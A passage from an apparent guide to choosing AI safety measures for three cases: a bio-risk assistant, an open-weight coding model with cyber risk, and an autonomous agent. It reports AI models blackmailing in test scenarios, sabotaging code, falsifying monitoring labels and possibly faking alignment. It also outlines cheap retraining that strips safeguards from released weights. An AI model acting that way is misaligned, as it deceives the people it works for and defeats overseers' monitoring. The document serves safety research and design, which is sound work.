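| Stricter | 5.0 | 1.9 + 1.2 = 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary, but must survive retraining | Can't reach it | 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 | Undefined |

At the stricter target, the capability saved is more than twice the standard error, so even one pair of runs gives fair evidence for the early measure. If the safety must survive retraining, noise hardly matters, because post-training alone fails however much capability is given up. Assuming the combined pipeline does survive, the developer has to choose between losing 2.7 points for that protection and keeping the weights private.

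### A closed general assistant with a biological risk

A company that runs a general assistant on its own servers may fear that someone will use it to develop a biological weapon. The danger comes from knowledge in the model, so filtering the pretraining data is one option. But the company keeps the weights private, so it can use classifiers to check every exchange, and Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to the compute.

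The deciding factor is that the assistant can also search the web. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use what they find, so the company would need classifiers even if it filtered the corpus.

Some of the company's customers are biologists who need the same knowledge. The text of a request usually isn't enough for a classifier to identify who is asking or why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that safeguards refuse legitimate questions and allow harmful ones because they lack this context, and proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. The company could do this with looser classifiers for registered laboratories, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2.

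A developer could filter the pretraining data and still serve specialists. One way, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote, is to connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use material only when a trusted user is present. A filtered model can still use information it is given, so the developer could control access to the capability by controlling access to the database.

The other is GRAM, which Roland and colleagues developed. It adds modules to the network during pretraining and confines each sensitive subject to its own module, which the developer can switch on or off for each user. The researchers consider separate models for separate users ideal but prohibitively expensive. One model with four modules could offer all 16 combinations of access to four sensitive subjects. In their tests, a single model approximated several filtered models at sizes from 50 million to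 5 billion parameters. Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models when the work came out in July 2026.

The safety target is strict because a single failure could be catastrophic, and classifiers sometimes fail. A narrow filter for weapons material with little legitimate use is a reasonable second layer, since Anthropic's experiment found no significant loss of general capability from light filtering. The filter might also slow down anyone who stole the weights. A broad filter is much harder to justify when the company has other ways to restrict the knowledge.

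The company should therefore rely mainly on refusal training, classifiers and verified access, and add the narrow filter when it next trains a base model. It can then loosen the classifiers within weeks if they block too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### An open-weight coding model with a cyber risk

Hacking requires both knowledge and skill. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same reasoning as fixing one. For example, removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, as Moonshot did, reversed only a sixth of the model's gain in hacking ability.

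Because the weights will be public, retraining is the attack to plan for. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models in about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost less than $100 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main obstacle, since the biology dataset they used, the others in its series and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 in total to make.

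That obstacle is probably smaller for hacking. Accounts of past attacks are easy to find, and a program can check automatically whether an exploit works, so an attacker could use reinforcement learning without writing example answers. The durability of a biology filter is therefore weak evidence that a hacking filter would last.

Nearly all of the model's users also need skills, such as debugging and managing memory, that are close to the dangerous ones, which favours precise filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A software project with a few security tests would be a typical example. Roland and colleagues' filter did little harm to performance on general text, including code, but a developer would still have to test the model on long coding projects.

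How much safety to require depends partly on what attackers can already download. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST, the American standards agency, describes GLM-5.2 as the open-weight model most capable at hacking as of June 2026. Removing a hacking ability from a new model would protect few people if GLM-5.2 already has it. Removing such abilities is most valuable when the new model would otherwise be the best hacking tool available to the public.

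If the base model already exists, the developer can still remove security material from midtraining and reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did. When it trains the next base model, it should filter the main corpus too. Before release, it should fine-tune a copy as an attacker would and test that copy with tools. If the copy exceeds the limit, no published measure reliably fixes the problem, so the developer should keep the weights private or release a weaker model.

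### An autonomous agent that might deceive or seek power

The third case is a closed agent that works for hours with email, code and other tools. The danger lies in how the model is disposed to act, so filtering is a poor main safeguard. A narrow filter that removes detailed accounts of monitoring may still be useful, because Tice and colleagues suggest that such accounts could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning.

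No customer needs an agent that deceives them, so the company doesn't have to preserve deceptive behaviour for specialists. Any loss of usefulness would come from weaker performance or excessive caution.

The evidence on alignment documents conflicts. OpenAI found no average improvement on agentic tests after midtraining on Tice and colleagues' documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained models on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

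OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios, and its later training left out safety, while Anthropic's documents explained a whole character, which its later training reinforced. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that documents about a model's intended principles can change what it learns from the same alignment training. Documents may work best as preparation for safety post-training, in which case testing them without it would understate their value.

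Late training alone can also improve behaviour substantially. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the improvement from training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests, which had cut misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%. The advice conversations also gave better results on a broader assessment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the subjects used in training and under adversarial pressure.

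The content of post-training can also undo this work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded models that had been trained to have a particular character for misbehaving. Their scores on misalignment tests got slightly worse, and no version of the written character consistently held up better than the others. A company that rewards an agent for cheating on coding tasks shouldn't expect documents from earlier in training to compensate.

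The best starting point for this agent is therefore post-training that includes tools and realistic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to that training produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tasks never required the tools. The company can add documents in midtraining if its own trials show a benefit.

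Tice and colleagues offer one reason to act earlier. A model that starts post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to pick up a bad goal and then pretend to be aligned to protect it. They didn't test this, and it is too speculative to justify changing a full pretraining run. No training stage has solved misalignment, so the company would still need to monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

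### Why to try midtraining first, and when the trial misleads

A late midtraining trial is often the best first test for added documents. The developer copies an existing model, trains one copy on the documents and another on ordinary text, and puts both through the same post-training. If the documents don't work, the developer still has the original model. Repeating those stages at full scale cost $19 million in the earlier example, and a trial on a smaller model would cost far less.

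The trial can make a measure look better than it is. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained models of up to 110 billion parameters to assign crews to trading voyages. They midtrained the largest on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing crews fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

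The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who ran only chat tests would have missed the change.

The results also depended on the post-training method. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34% when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning in which the model didn't reason before answering. A trial that stops after supervised fine-tuning could therefore greatly overstate the benefit for an agent.

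Midtraining transferred unevenly to rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Most conditions were run only once, and the task is much simpler than a real agent's work, so these figures are best read as a warning about what to test.

A trial can also make a measure look worse than it is. Baines and colleagues found no effect at any dose they tried in their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, so a developer who tested only that model would have dropped the idea. A developer can learn little about filtering from a midtraining trial, because the base model has already been trained on the subject, and needs to train small models from scratch instead.

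### Signs of a wrong choice after release

| What the developer notices | Likely mistake | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists leave while other customers stay | The measure removed or blocked knowledge they need | Verified access, or a separate version with the knowledge restored |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Refusal training or classifiers are too strict | New classifier rules, then better refusal examples |
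| Safety disappears after fine-tuning | The protection depends on late training alone | Safety tests for every fine-tuned copy, and a filter for the next base if the danger is knowledge |
| The model recovers missing knowledge through tools | The developer relied on a filter alone | Classifiers that read search results as well as answers |

When specialists complain, their examples can show which stage is responsible. Refusals point to post-training or the classifiers. Confident but wrong answers about one subject are more likely to come from a pretraining data filter, and the developer can check by giving the model a good reference text. If the answers improve sharply, the model lacked facts, and the filter would do little to hinder an attacker with a search engine.

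Closed models can also lose safety after fine-tuning if the company lets customers train their own copies. This can happen even when the customer intends no harm, because training on harmless text can undo a safety measure added late in training, such as circuit breaking. The company can test each copy before allowing its use.

A developer that publishes weights will see few of these signs because it has no record of what people ask or how they retrain the model. It has to look for them before release by giving the model to specialists, fine-tuning copies on both harmless and dangerous text, and testing those copies with search switched on.
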